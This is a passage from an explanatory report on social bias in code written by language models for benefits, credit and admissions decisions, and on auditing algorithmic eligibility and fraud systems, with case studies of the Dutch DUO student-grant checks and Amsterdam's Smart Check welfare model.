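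Studies calculate the score in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable. Huang and colleagues divide by all the programs, which would give 60 percent here. Chen and colleagues call a function biased only if changing the characteristic alters the result for more than a tenth of the people in a dataset. They chose that threshold themselves and acknowledge that there is no theoretical basis for any particular threshold. A function that wrongly refused 90 people out of 1,000 because of their sex would count as unbiased under this definition.

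Huang and colleagues gave five models 334 coding tasks. The code that GPT-4 Turbo wrote depended on age in 52 percent of the tasks. When they repeated each task five times, at least one of the programs depended on age in 84 percent of the tasks. A team that keeps asking a model for new versions until one works should therefore test the version it keeps for bias, even if it has already tested earlier ones.

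### Solar

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) describes Solar, the largest test that covers public benefits. Of its 343 tasks, 51 involve deciding who should receive a social benefit, 51 concern university admission and awards, and the rest cover areas such as licences, health programmes and jobs. The researchers wrote a few tasks for each category, had GPT-4o draft more and then corrected the drafts. The prompts look much like the childcare example above, with a list of fields and a neutral one-line description.

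Four models each wrote five programs per task, for a total of 1,715 programs per model. Solar ran paired tests on each program. The table shows the percentage of runnable programs that failed, over all seven traits and for three of them.

| Model | Any trait | Age | Gender | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 60.6 | 31.3 | 20.9 | 33.2 |
| codechat-bison (Google) | 40.1 | 21.8 | 14.7 | 10.4 |
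| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 36.3 | 14.7 | 5.3 | 22.7 |
| CodeLlama 70B (Meta) | 28.3 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 17.5 |

These figures pool all the categories, so the rate for benefits alone may be higher or lower.

The models also differed in whom they favoured. When race affected the result, GPT-3.5 Turbo most often favoured Black people and codechat-bison most often favoured white people, while CodeLlama favoured Asian people. Claude 3 Haiku rarely used race, but when it did, its bias was the most lopsided. An agency that switched models could therefore change which applicants lose out, even if it kept the same prompt.

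*Temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, also affected the results. Developers often lower it to get repeatable code, but no single setting was safest for every model. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's score from 28 to 65 percent and reduced codechat-bison's from 40 to 19 percent.

### Admissions, credit and the test cases themselves

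For student aid, the closest evidence comes from college admissions. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a sample function that scored candidates on relevant qualities and asked them to write a similar one for a particular job, university course or medical treatment. The list of fields for the new function included traits such as race or, for admissions, parents' income and education. All the models gave extra points to applicants whose parents held advanced degrees. Most also favoured applicants from high-income families, though GPT-4o was more balanced.

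Du and colleagues also had models write test cases, which were more biased than the functions. When asked for an example of someone at high risk of HIV, the models frequently made up a Black man. Such bias matters to an agency that tests its software on applicants invented by a model. If the model always makes the pensioner a widow and the student 20 years old, the tests will miss a fault that affects widowers or 40-year-old students.

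In credit, Chen and colleagues treated only sex as protected, citing European and German law. But when GPT-4o could choose the criteria, age made a substantial difference in 94 of its 100 functions. Because these functions were not derived from loan records, Regulation B would treat them as judgmental systems, which may use age only in narrow ways. An evaluation based on American law would have produced a much worse result for the same code.

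Lenders may also ask a language model to write the program that trains a scoring model. Bui and colleagues compared such training programs with programs that use if-statements, using 350 prompts based on seven datasets, including one on creditworthiness. On average across ten language models, a given sensitive trait appeared in about 59 percent of the if-statement programs and about 88 percent of the training programs. The researchers checked a sample by hand, and every program in it used the trait as an ordinary predictor, with no step to detect or correct unequal results.

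The 88 percent figure measures something different from the Solar scores. It counts any trait the program feeds to the scoring model, although the trained model might give that trait hardly any weight. In a US credit model, this distinction makes little difference for sex, because Regulation B bans using sex outright but does not do the same for age.

### Asking the model to be fair

*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Solar study, tested the obvious remedy of telling the model to avoid bias. It tried two additions to the prompt. One read "Let's think step by step. Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness." The other put "You are a fair and impartial code developer" before the same words. The table gives the percentage of biased programs.

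| Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Fair developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6 | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| codechat-bison | 40.1 | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3 | 36.7 | 48.8 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3 | 25.7 | 25.1 |

Only CodeLlama improved, and its improvement was small. The step-by-step result for Claude 3 Haiku may be a copying error, since all its bias figures also appear in another table for the plain prompt. Rabbi and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning brings out a model's stereotypes. Another possible reason is that a request for fairness draws attention to gender and race, and the model then writes conditions about them. Du and colleagues noticed that GPT models sometimes gave women extra points, with an explanation in the output that this would promote diversity.

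Specific instructions worked far better than a general instruction to "be fair". When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o which characteristic was protected before it chose its criteria, the score fell to zero for every characteristic they tried, in data on credit, income and reoffending. An instruction such as "sex is a protected attribute" specifies what the model should leave out, so the model doesn't have to infer what fairness requires.

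That remedy can go wrong in a benefits agency. If a programmer tries to prevent age bias by telling the model that age is protected, the model may drop the exemption for pensioners of 67 and over when it writes the heating-grant rule, and Anna Berg would lose her grant. Whoever writes the instruction has to read the statute and state which traits it uses and how.

### Models that reason first

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects bias, using the FairCoder tasks and nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Some were reasoning models whose reasoning could be switched on or off. For the others, the researchers added "Let's think step-by-step!" to the prompt, which did not mention fairness.

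The average share of biased programs fell from 0.64 without reasoning to 0.40 with it. Code quality, as measured by PyLint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, fell from 0.72 to 0.59. The two changes may be connected. Three of the nine models account for more than three quarters of the fall in bias, and the quality of their code collapsed:

| Model | Biased programs, before → after | Code quality, before → after |
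|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.80 → 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.78 → 0.21 | 0.47 → 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.56 → 0.07 | 0.83 → 0.47 |

Sun and colleagues measured bias by searching the code for conditions that add or subtract points for a trait. Such a search finds less in a broken or unfinished program, so some of the apparent progress may come from worse code. The other six models improved by only 0.08 on average, and one of them, Qwen3 8B, got slightly worse. The conflict with the Solar follow-up, in which step-by-step prompts did not help most models, is therefore smaller than it first appears.

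Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label each piece of written reasoning as biased or not, and its labels matched human judgement in 82 percent of a sample of 216. Biased code was much more common after biased reasoning than after unbiased reasoning, so the reasoning was a useful warning sign. In the medical tasks, GPT-5.1 labelled 74 percent of the reasoning as biased.

The code could be biased even when the model's reasoning showed no bias. In one example, the reasoning included a reminder to be cautious about bias and not to disadvantage any group, but the code gave a point to any applicant who was male or belonged to a minority. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed this rule.

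The researchers built a tool, ProbeDebias, that acts on this warning sign. A small add-on to the model detects biased reasoning, a second language model rewrites it, and the first model then writes its code from the new version. On the FairCoder tasks, the tool cut the share of biased programs from 56 to 9 percent with almost no loss of quality. When the researchers tried it without retraining on 32 Solar tasks, some of them about public benefits, the share fell only from 60.0 to 54.4 percent of 320 programs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A remedy that works on hiring and admissions may therefore not work on benefits.

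### Test results as feedback

Telling the model exactly which test its code failed has produced the largest improvements. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the results of their tests on its code and asked it to repair the code, its bias score fell from 59.9 percent to as little as 4.8 percent. Ling and colleagues did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo over three rounds, and its score fell from 60.6 percent to 29.2, then 15.4, then 8.8 percent. The programs also did better on a check of whether they used the relevant fields, so the model was not simply deleting conditions at random.

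Both studies used the same tests to give the model feedback and to calculate the final score. A program can pass every test and still discriminate in a way the tests do not cover. The method also depends on someone correctly listing the sensitive traits in advance. If that person had listed age as sensitive for the heating grant, each round of feedback would have pushed the model further from the statute.

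### A separate reviewer

Rabbi and colleagues looked for a method that does not need tests. They divided the work among several copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each with its own instructions:

1. An analyst reads the task and sorts the fields into required and restricted. Any field that the task does not clearly need is restricted.
2. A developer writes the code from the task and this list.
3. A reviewer compares the code with the list and reports any restricted field that the code uses and any required field that it ignores.
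4. A repairer rewrites the code, and the review starts again, for up to three rounds.

The score fell from 48.4 percent for the first draft to 16.9 percent after three rounds, while the use of relevant fields rose from 75.8 to 84.0 percent. Bias by gender, race and religion almost disappeared, and bias by age fell from 28.0 to 3.5 percent. The researchers tested the method only on GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran each task once.

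The analyst's rule that a field is restricted unless the task needs it resembles the earlier advice to delete every variable without a legal basis. Rabbi and colleagues give a good reason for the rule. If the analyst wrongly restricts a field such as income, the program will fail an ordinary test and someone will notice, but if the analyst wrongly allows gender, the program will run normally and the test will not show the mistake.

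Bias by employment status fell only from 22.2 to 16.6 percent after review. The researchers suggest that the reviewer, a copy of the same model as the developer, also associates jobs with income and therefore does not flag the condition.

Giving every role responsibility for fairness worked less well. In another experiment, the researchers had models act as a traditional software team, with a requirements engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. When they added "You should consider fairness to avoid social bias" to every role, the share of biased programs rose from 24.5 percent (about 72 of 294) to 31.1 percent (about 91 of 293). They attribute the rise to a diffusion of responsibility, but they ran each version only once, so chance could also explain it. The evidence that early planning helps is stronger, since the share was 37.0 percent without the requirements engineer and the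 tester.

A language model can also review existing code. Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code*, labelled biased Python programs by hand and compared several models' judgements with their own. Google's Gemini found 96 percent of the biased code, and 84 percent of its warnings were correct. The open model qwen3-coder found 80 percent, and 69 percent of its warnings were correct. For every 100 biased programs, Gemini would miss about four and raise about 18 false alarms. That is good enough for a first check before a person reads the code. But the labelled programs came from short tasks like those of Huang and colleagues, where a biased condition is usually easy to see, and a benefits system with thousands of rules would be harder to review.

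### What the score leaves out

The Code Bias Score treats any effect of a sensitive trait as bias, but the law often requires eligibility to depend on such a trait. To illustrate this problem, the table compares three versions of the heating grant program, both when the person who sets up the test lists age as sensitive and when they list it as relevant.

| Version of the program | Follows the statute? | If age is sensitive | If age is relevant |
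|---|---|---|---|
| Exempts state pensioners from 67 | Yes | Biased | Unbiased |
| Leaves out the exemption | No | Unbiased | Unbiased |
| Exempts state pensioners from 75 | No | Biased | Unbiased |

When age is listed as a sensitive attribute, the only correct program fails the test and the program that refuses Anna Berg passes. All three programs pass when age is listed as relevant, including the one that makes her wait five more years.

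Solar reduces this problem by giving each category its own list of relevant fields. The list for social benefits includes income, employee status, years of service and household size, and the list for licences includes age. Its second measure, Pass@attribute, checks whether a program uses the relevant fields and ignores the sensitive ones. This would catch the program that leaves out the exemption, because that program never reads the applicant's age, but not the one that starts the exemption at 75, because, as Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge, the measure does not check whether a program uses a field correctly.

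Those lists come from the researchers and GPT-4o, not from legislation. This matters for traits such as employment status, which Solar tests as sensitive unless the task lists it as relevant. It is one of the traits on which models fail most often, but unemployment benefit has to depend on it, and many other schemes lawfully do. Some of these failures could therefore be conditions that a real statute would contain, while others could be inventions like the one that refused the student mother, and the score does not distinguish between them.

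FairCoder, by contrast, treats parents' income as sensitive in college admissions. This makes sense because giving extra points to the children of rich parents is hard to defend. But the Pell Grant formula has to use parents' income for most younger students, so by FairCoder's definition every program that correctly calculates Pell Grants would be biased. The models tested in FairCoder also mostly favoured the rich, while the Pell formula favours the poor.

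The score also misses proxies, a limitation that Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge in Solar, and Sun and colleagues in FairCoder. The Dutch student-finance formula, for example, would have scored zero for migration background.

A low bias score means that the code does not react directly to the traits someone chose to test. A team still has to compare the code with the statute and check results for real groups of applicants.

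### From toy tasks to real policy

These studies provide little evidence about the strongest models now in use. The four models tested in Solar date from 2022 to 2024. The reasoning study used modest-sized open models, and the newest model named as a code writer in any of the studies is OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the strongest models of late 2026, or of coding agents, which can read a whole set of files, run their own tests and revise their work over many steps. Better models might need fewer warnings about sex and race. They might also get better at finding fields that predict an outcome. The models in the study by Bui and colleagues already did this when they dropped favourite colours and kept race.

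The tasks also differ from an agency's work. A Solar program is a single Python function that returns yes or no for one invented person, and the model has to make up the rule because the prompt doesn't give one. An agency would give the model the statute and the policy manual. A model given the limit of 1,500 and the age of 67 has to make up less of the rule, so the published rates probably overstate how often it would add a condition on sex. But a model can make other mistakes when following a legal text.

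*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested how well language models turn tax rules and the facts of a case into a *logic program*, a set of formal statements that a separate program uses to work out the answer. In the hardest version of the test, the model had to translate some of the statute itself, without examples. The smaller models solved at most a few cases this way, although some of them did well when they answered the question directly. The larger models solved at least 10 percent of the cases, and OpenAI's o3 did better in this version than in any other. This suggests that small models' results are a poor guide to how well a strong model can translate legislation.

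The paper also describes a promising approach in which models translate statutes into code once, in advance, and the program applies the same rules to every case. This suits a benefits agency better than asking a model about each applicant, because staff can review the translation before it goes live and two people with the same facts will get the same answer. But a mistake in the translation affects everyone to whom the mistaken rule applies.

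Researchers have worked for several years on turning benefits policies into code. *Envisioning a Human-AI collaborative system to transform policies into decision models* described an early prototype for social-services eligibility, in which people and a model would build the rules together. The Georgetown experiments of March 2025 applied language models to the policies for SNAP and Medicaid. These programmes are a harder test than a single tax statute, because states add their own rules to the federal ones and revise them often. A model that has learned last year's income limit, or another state's, can produce code that looks right but refuses people who qualify.

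A reviewer should check a model's translation for the errors that human programmers have made, such as misplaced exceptions, figures never adjusted for inflation and requirements with no basis in law. A bias test would detect only the last of these, and only if the requirement involved a listed trait.

A term that the law leaves undefined is a particular risk, because the model will usually fill the gap without saying so. For the heating grant, a model could easily write:

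```
lives_on_state_pension = (other_income == 0)
```

This reading refuses Anna Berg, who draws 40 a month from a former employer's scheme. The line contains no protected characteristic and follows a possible meaning of the statute, so neither a bias score nor a quick legal check would flag it. It would also fall more heavily on whichever sex more often has a small workplace pension. The agency can reduce the risk by telling the model to cite a provision for each condition and to leave a gap where it finds none:

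```
# SOURCE: none found. "Live on a state pension" is undefined.
lives_on_state_pension = ASK_POLICY_STAFF
```

The program will not run until someone at the agency has decided what the words mean. A model can still cite the wrong section or fail to notice that a term is unclear, so the person who checks its citations also needs to read the statute.

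## Testing the decisions for bias

A reviewer can check every line of the heating-grant program against the statute and still miss a fault, because the decisions also depend on the data feeds and older code around the program. The team therefore has to run the complete system on applications and check the results. Paired tests and boundary tests need only invented or old applications, so the team can run them before the software goes live. Group comparisons need real decisions, and often information on sex or origin that the agency does not hold.

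### Paired tests

Before anyone runs the program, policy staff fill in a table of the differences that the statute calls for.

| Change | Applicant | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Female to male | Anyone | No change |
| Aged 40 to 50 | Anyone | No change |
| Aged 66 to 67 | State pension of 1,620 a month | Refusal becomes approval |
| Aged 66 to 67 | State pension of 1,400 a month | Approval both times |
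| Aged 66 to 67 | Wage of 1,620 a month, no state pension | Refusal both times |

If changing an applicant's sex alters any decision, the program applies a criterion that is not in the statute. If the program still refuses the pensioner with 1,620 at 67, it is missing the exemption. The bias scores for model-written code would count only the first error, but an agency has to fix both.

Testing one pair per row can miss bias. Suppose the program has a stray condition that refuses divorced women with incomes above 1,200. Changing Anna Berg to Anton Berg would not reveal it, because the program approves her as a pensioner before it reaches that line. To find such errors, the team can take 5,000 past applications, switch the sex on each and list every one whose result changes. Past applications contain combinations that testers might not think of. The team can also invent cases for groups that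 rarely apply.

A tester who switches a characteristic has to change everything that reveals it. If the tester changes the `sex` field but leaves the name Anna and the identity number, a program that works out sex from the name will return the same result and pass the test. St George's medical school took points off for non-European names, so switching a separate field for ethnic origin would have changed nothing.

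For a scoring model, the team should compare the scores as well as the decisions. If the cut-off is 60 and switching an applicant's sex lowers her score from 80 to 70, she still gets the loan, but the same ten-point drop would disqualify someone who scored 65. A US lender that scores age can test the rule for older applicants in the same way. It scores the same applicant at every age from 18 to 61 and then at 62 and over, and no score at 62 or over may be lower than the highest score at a younger age.

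### Boundary tests

The heating grant is for people with incomes of 1,500 or less, so the team submits three test applications for a 40-year-old, with incomes of 1,499.99, 1,500.00 and 1,500.01. The program should approve the first two and refuse the third. If a programmer typed `<` instead of `<=`, it will refuse the second as well. If the tax office's feed rounds incomes to whole numbers, the program will approve someone with an income of 1,500.40, because it receives 1,500.

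The birthday needs the same treatment. Take a pensioner with 1,620 a month who was born on 10 March 1960 and turns 67 on 10 March 2027. The program should refuse her on 9 March and approve her on 10 March. Programmers sometimes calculate age with a shortcut, and two common ones fail this test:

```
age = this_year - birth_year       # 67 from 1 January 2027
age = days_since_birth / 365       # 67 from 22 February 2027
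```

The second formula ignores the sixteen leap days in her life, so it treats her as 67 sixteen days early. Both errors favour her, so she is unlikely to complain. The same shortcuts would cut people off too soon in a programme that ends at a certain age, such as a youth grant. Someone born on 29 February needs a separate case, because the statute may not specify whether they turn 67 on 28 February or 1 March.

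The team should also test what happens when two conditions change on different days. If the pension office records a new pension only at the end of the month, an applicant who is old enough will have no pension on record, and the program will refuse her for three weeks.

In DUO's points table, an 18-year-old in higher professional education who lived 10 kilometres from their parents scored 75, a high risk, while one who lived slightly farther away scored 50, a medium risk. Some groups scored exactly 60, the cut-off for high risk, such as 23-year-old university students living within a kilometre of their parents (75 × 0.8). If a programmer had written "more than 60" instead of "60 or more", the agency would have treated everyone in these groups as a medium risk. Testing cases at and just past each limit can show whether the code applies the policy's limits correctly, but not whether those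 limits are justified.

### Comparing approval rates

Paired tests cannot find proxies, so the team also has to compare results across real groups of applicants. Suppose the heating agency approves 2,400 of 6,000 women (40 percent) and 2,000 of 4,000 men (50 percent) in its first year. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.8.

The team first has to rule out chance. Even if the program treated women and men alike, their approval rates would differ a little from year to year. With 10,000 applicants, the standard error, the typical size of such random differences, is about one percentage point, so a gap of ten points is far too large to be random. If the agency had approved 24 of only 60 women and 20 of only 40 men, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but the standard error would be about ten points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time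 in three, so the team could conclude nothing.

A clear gap can still be small. With 60,000 women and 40,000 men, approval rates of 40 and 41 percent would differ by more than chance can easily explain, though few people would call the difference serious. Auditors therefore often look at the ratio of the two rates as well. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The heating grant's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it just passes, but one fewer approval among the 6,000 women would make it fail.

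The rule comes from hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, and other federal agencies included it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It was only a guide in employment and has never been a legal threshold for benefits or credit. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against job discrimination. Mondaq notes that they were still in the federal code at that point. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretive parts of the Guidelines from January 2027, but had not done so when National Law Review described the plan. According to the EEOC, rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

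A team can keep calculating the ratio whatever happens to the Guidelines, since the law firm Ogletree Deakins describes this kind of analysis as a statistical method and not a separate theory of discrimination. But for benefits programs that approve nearly everyone, it is better to compare refusal rates. If a program approves 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the ratio is 0.92 and the program passes easily, yet women are five times as likely to be refused (10 percent against 2 percent).

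### Counting wrongful refusals

In a means-tested scheme, even a large and statistically clear gap in approval rates is little evidence of bias unless we know which applicants were entitled. The table gives two possible explanations for the heating agency's figures, both assuming that it approved nobody wrongly.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Approved | 2,400 (40%) | 2,000 (50%) |
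| **If the program makes mistakes:** entitled | 2,700 | 2,050 |
| Wrongly refused | 300 (11.1%) | 50 (2.4%) |
| **If the program is accurate:** entitled | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 0 | 0 |

The rows on wrongful refusals show the percentage of entitled people whom the software refuses. Each sex's approval rate is the same in both cases. In the first case, the program refuses entitled women more than four times as often as entitled men. In the second, it applies the statute perfectly, and women have a lower approval rate only because a larger share of female applicants had incomes over the limit. If the program is accurate, any remaining unfairness comes from the written rule, and the question is whether the law allows that rule's unequal effect.

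Equal approval rates can also hide wrongful refusals. Suppose the agency approved 40 percent of each sex, but 3,000 of the 6,000 women and only 1,600 of the 4,000 men were entitled. If everyone it approved was entitled, the ratio of approval rates would be 1.0, yet it would have wrongly refused 600 women and no men.

To find out which case it is in, the agency can draw a random sample of refusals and have experienced caseworkers decide them again from the original documents, without seeing the program's answer. Say they review 300 refused women and 300 refused men and find that 25 of the women and 8 of the men were entitled. The agency refused 3,600 women and 2,000 men in total, so it estimates that it wrongly refused about 300 women and 53 men. With samples of this size, the true wrongful refusal rate probably lies between 7 and 15 percent for women and between 1 and 5 percent for men. Six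 hundred reviews are enough to show a difference here, and they also give the team 33 cases to search for the fault.

The sample of decisions has to be random. If the agency reviewed only the refusals that people appealed, it would learn only about applicants who understood the refusal letter and had time to object. The sample also has to include approvals if the agency wants to know whether the program wrongly approves people. A review of decisions can't cover people who never applied.

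### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used its risk score for more than ten years without making these comparisons. As Holstege and colleagues set out, DUO sorted the scores into bands:

| Score | Risk category |
|---|---|
| 80 to 180 | Very high |
| 60 to 79 | High |
| 40 to 59 | Medium |
| 20 to 39 | Low |
| 1 to 19 | Very low |
| 0 | Unknown, for example because the parents' address was missing |

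An 18-year-old in the lowest vocational courses who had the same postcode as her parents but a different house number scored 144. A 23-year-old university student who lived 60 kilometres from their parents scored 8. The designers chose these criteria based on "experiences" and "common sense", according to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*.

DUO's caseworkers chose whom to visit from the scored list, concentrating on the three highest bands. They favoured students who lived with a relative or an older person, or whose home seemed small for the number of people registered there. They left out students who lived alone, in student housing or as a couple. Students from poorer families are probably less likely to live alone or in student housing, so the caseworkers' choices could add to the score's bias.

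Private contractors made the checks unannounced and could ask students to open cupboards and show clothes, toiletries or medication. If nobody was in, they could question the neighbours. After a 2011 change in the law, DUO only had to show it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address. The student then had to repay about 2,000 euros for each year of the grant and pay a fine of up to half that sum, or all of it for a second offence.

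Journalists exposed the pattern in June 2023 by asking 32 lawyers about the students they had represented against DUO. The lawyers reported that 367 of 376 (97.6 percent) had a migration background. That share was high enough to justify an investigation, even though students who hire lawyers are not a random sample and the lawyers judged their clients' backgrounds themselves. The minister stopped the risk profiling and told DUO to choose students at random while outside researchers examined it.

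### Auditing without individual ethnicity data

DUO had no record of any student's ethnic origin, and European privacy law restricts the collection of such data. The auditors worked around this in two ways. First, they asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for totals. The office had data on where students and their parents were born, and it could match this data to the list of grant recipients in a secure environment and return only counts, rounded to the nearest ten.

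The second was a clustering method that needs no data on origin at all. Holstege and colleagues applied it to 214,599 students who received the grant in 2014, leaving out 34,050 whose risk was unknown. It works as follows:

1. The tool sets aside a fifth of the students and puts the rest into one group.
2. It finds the group in which the high-risk ratings are most mixed and splits it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance from parents stay together.
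3. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough, and repeats the process until no group can be split further.
4. It assigns the students it set aside to the finished groups and tests whether the rates of high-risk ratings still differ.

The last step is necessary because the tool searches for differences and would find some even in random data. Checking them on students it has not used before guards against this. The tool produced three groups:

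| Group | Students | Who they were | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students, mostly far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mostly in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More often in vocational courses and near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The differences also appeared among the students the researchers had set aside. For the last column, they used official totals to estimate the share of students in each group with a non-European background. Statistics Netherlands could provide this share for each of the 160 possible combinations of education, age and distance categories. If a group contained 600 students from a combination where the share was 50 percent and 400 from one where it was 20 percent, the estimate for the group would be 38 percent.

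Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2019, when new students in higher education no longer received the grant. This time there were two groups. The formula rated 46 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second as high risk. An estimated 36 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second had a non-European background.

The clustering result is unsurprising, because the researchers clustered students on the same three facts that the formula scored. Anyone with the points table could have predicted that vocational students living near their parents would score highest. The important discovery, who those students were, came from the statistics office. An agency without such help would have to work out whether a high-scoring group overlaps with a protected one, and Holstege and colleagues accept that human experts must make that judgement. The tool should be more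 useful for a learned model with dozens of inputs, where nobody can read the high-risk groups off a table.

An audit also has to check the steps that follow the score. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, a follow-up by the Dutch non-profit that audited the system for DUO, compared the share of students with a migration background at each later step, including manual selection, home visits and successful objections. Suppose that 20 percent of all grant recipients have a migration background, along with 30 percent of those the formula rates high risk and 45 percent of those caseworkers then visit. Correcting the formula would remove only the smaller part of this overrepresentation. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that in the real case the discrimination grew at every stage.

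The auditors used all grant recipients as the baseline for measuring bias, as the minister explained in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of parliament. DUO could therefore argue that the selected groups broke the rules more often. Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces*, the first part of the audit, called the risk profile effective and simple. DUO penalised about 10,000 of the roughly 22,000 students whom inspectors visited between 2012 and 2023, which may look like a good success rate.

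That figure proves little, though, because DUO had no random sample to compare it with, so nobody knows what share of students in the low-risk bands inspectors would have caught. The penalties are not a reliable count of fraud either, because the standard of proof was low and DUO lost about a quarter of the cases that went to court. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had never evaluated the algorithm (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024). If DUO had sent a tenth of its inspectors to randomly chosen students from the start, it would have had evidence for or against its formula within a year or two.

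### The ruling, the refunds and the compensation

On 29 October 2024 the district court in Overijssel ruled on one student's appeal. According to a ministerial letter published by DUO, the court held that the discriminatory selection had made the evidence from the check unlawful, so DUO could not use it. The court annulled DUO's decision. Under this reasoning, it did not matter whether the student had lived at the address. Thousands of other penalties rested on evidence DUO had obtained in the same way.

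Without waiting for thousands of appeals, the government announced in November 2024 that it would reverse every penalty based on the risk profile from 2012 to June 2023. It set aside 61 million euros for about 10,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*. DUO began the refunds in September 2025 and expects to finish them in 2028.

In April 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was also liable for the harm the checks had caused. Her letter to parliament, published by the Dutch Ministry of Education (2026), states that the decisions had breached the ban on discrimination and data protection law, and that the home visits had violated students' privacy. It sets out three offers:

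| Students | Number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited but not penalised | About 12,000 | 500 euros |
| Visited and penalised | About 10,000 | 2,000 euros plus interest, or an individual assessment |
| Visited in trials from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | The same amounts, if they come forward |

Students who choose the individual assessment give up the 2,000 euros and may end up with less. The ministry has set aside 80 million euros, about half of it for administration and 4 million for independent legal advice. DUO will handle the claims itself, although some former students doubted that it would be objective. The process may last until 2030.

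Some of the money will go to students who did break the rules. The minister accepts this because DUO can no longer rely on the evidence that would distinguish them from the others. The total bill, including the refunds, is about 141 million euros. DUO could have checked the formula against the statistics office's figures at any point in eleven years.

### Amsterdam's attempt to remove bias

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, before and after launch. The city was using it to replace the first step in its checks, in which caseworkers decide which applications to pass to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people and be right more often.

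Smart Check gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and its designers left out postcodes because they can be a proxy for ethnic origin. The software learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city flagged applications that scored above 0.56. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted its data protection officer, outside experts and the consulting firm Deloitte, and dropped some variables after objections from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council still opposed the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

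In 2022 the city ran the model on old applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

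#### Which rate to equalise

How unfair the first model was depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by a group of investigative journalists to whom the city gave the model and its test results, compares applicants with and without Dutch citizenship. Converted to numbers per 1,000 applicants, its figures are:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
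|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on every measure except the third, where Dutch applicants did worse because flags against them were more likely to be mistakes. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

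That choice is reasonable, but it does not give honest applicants in both groups the same chance of being wrongly flagged. By these figures, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applications and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch ones were sound. If the city had cut wrong flags to 137 per 1,000 applications in both groups, 34 percent of non-Dutch people with sound applications would still have been wrongly flagged, compared with 26 percent of Dutch people with sound applications.

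No adjustment can equalise every error rate between groups that differ in their share of faulty applications. Suppose that 470 of 1,000 Dutch and 600 of 1,000 non-Dutch applications are faulty, and that in each group the model finds half of the faulty ones and 36 percent of its flags are wrong. It then wrongly flags 132 of the 530 sound Dutch applications, or 25 percent, and 169 of the 400 sound non-Dutch ones, or 42 percent. To close that gap, the model would have to miss more of the faulty non-Dutch applications or make its flags less reliable for one group than for the other. The groups may not really have differed that much, because the city's staff decided which applications were faulty and the city admitted that their labels were partly subjective.

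#### Reweighting the data

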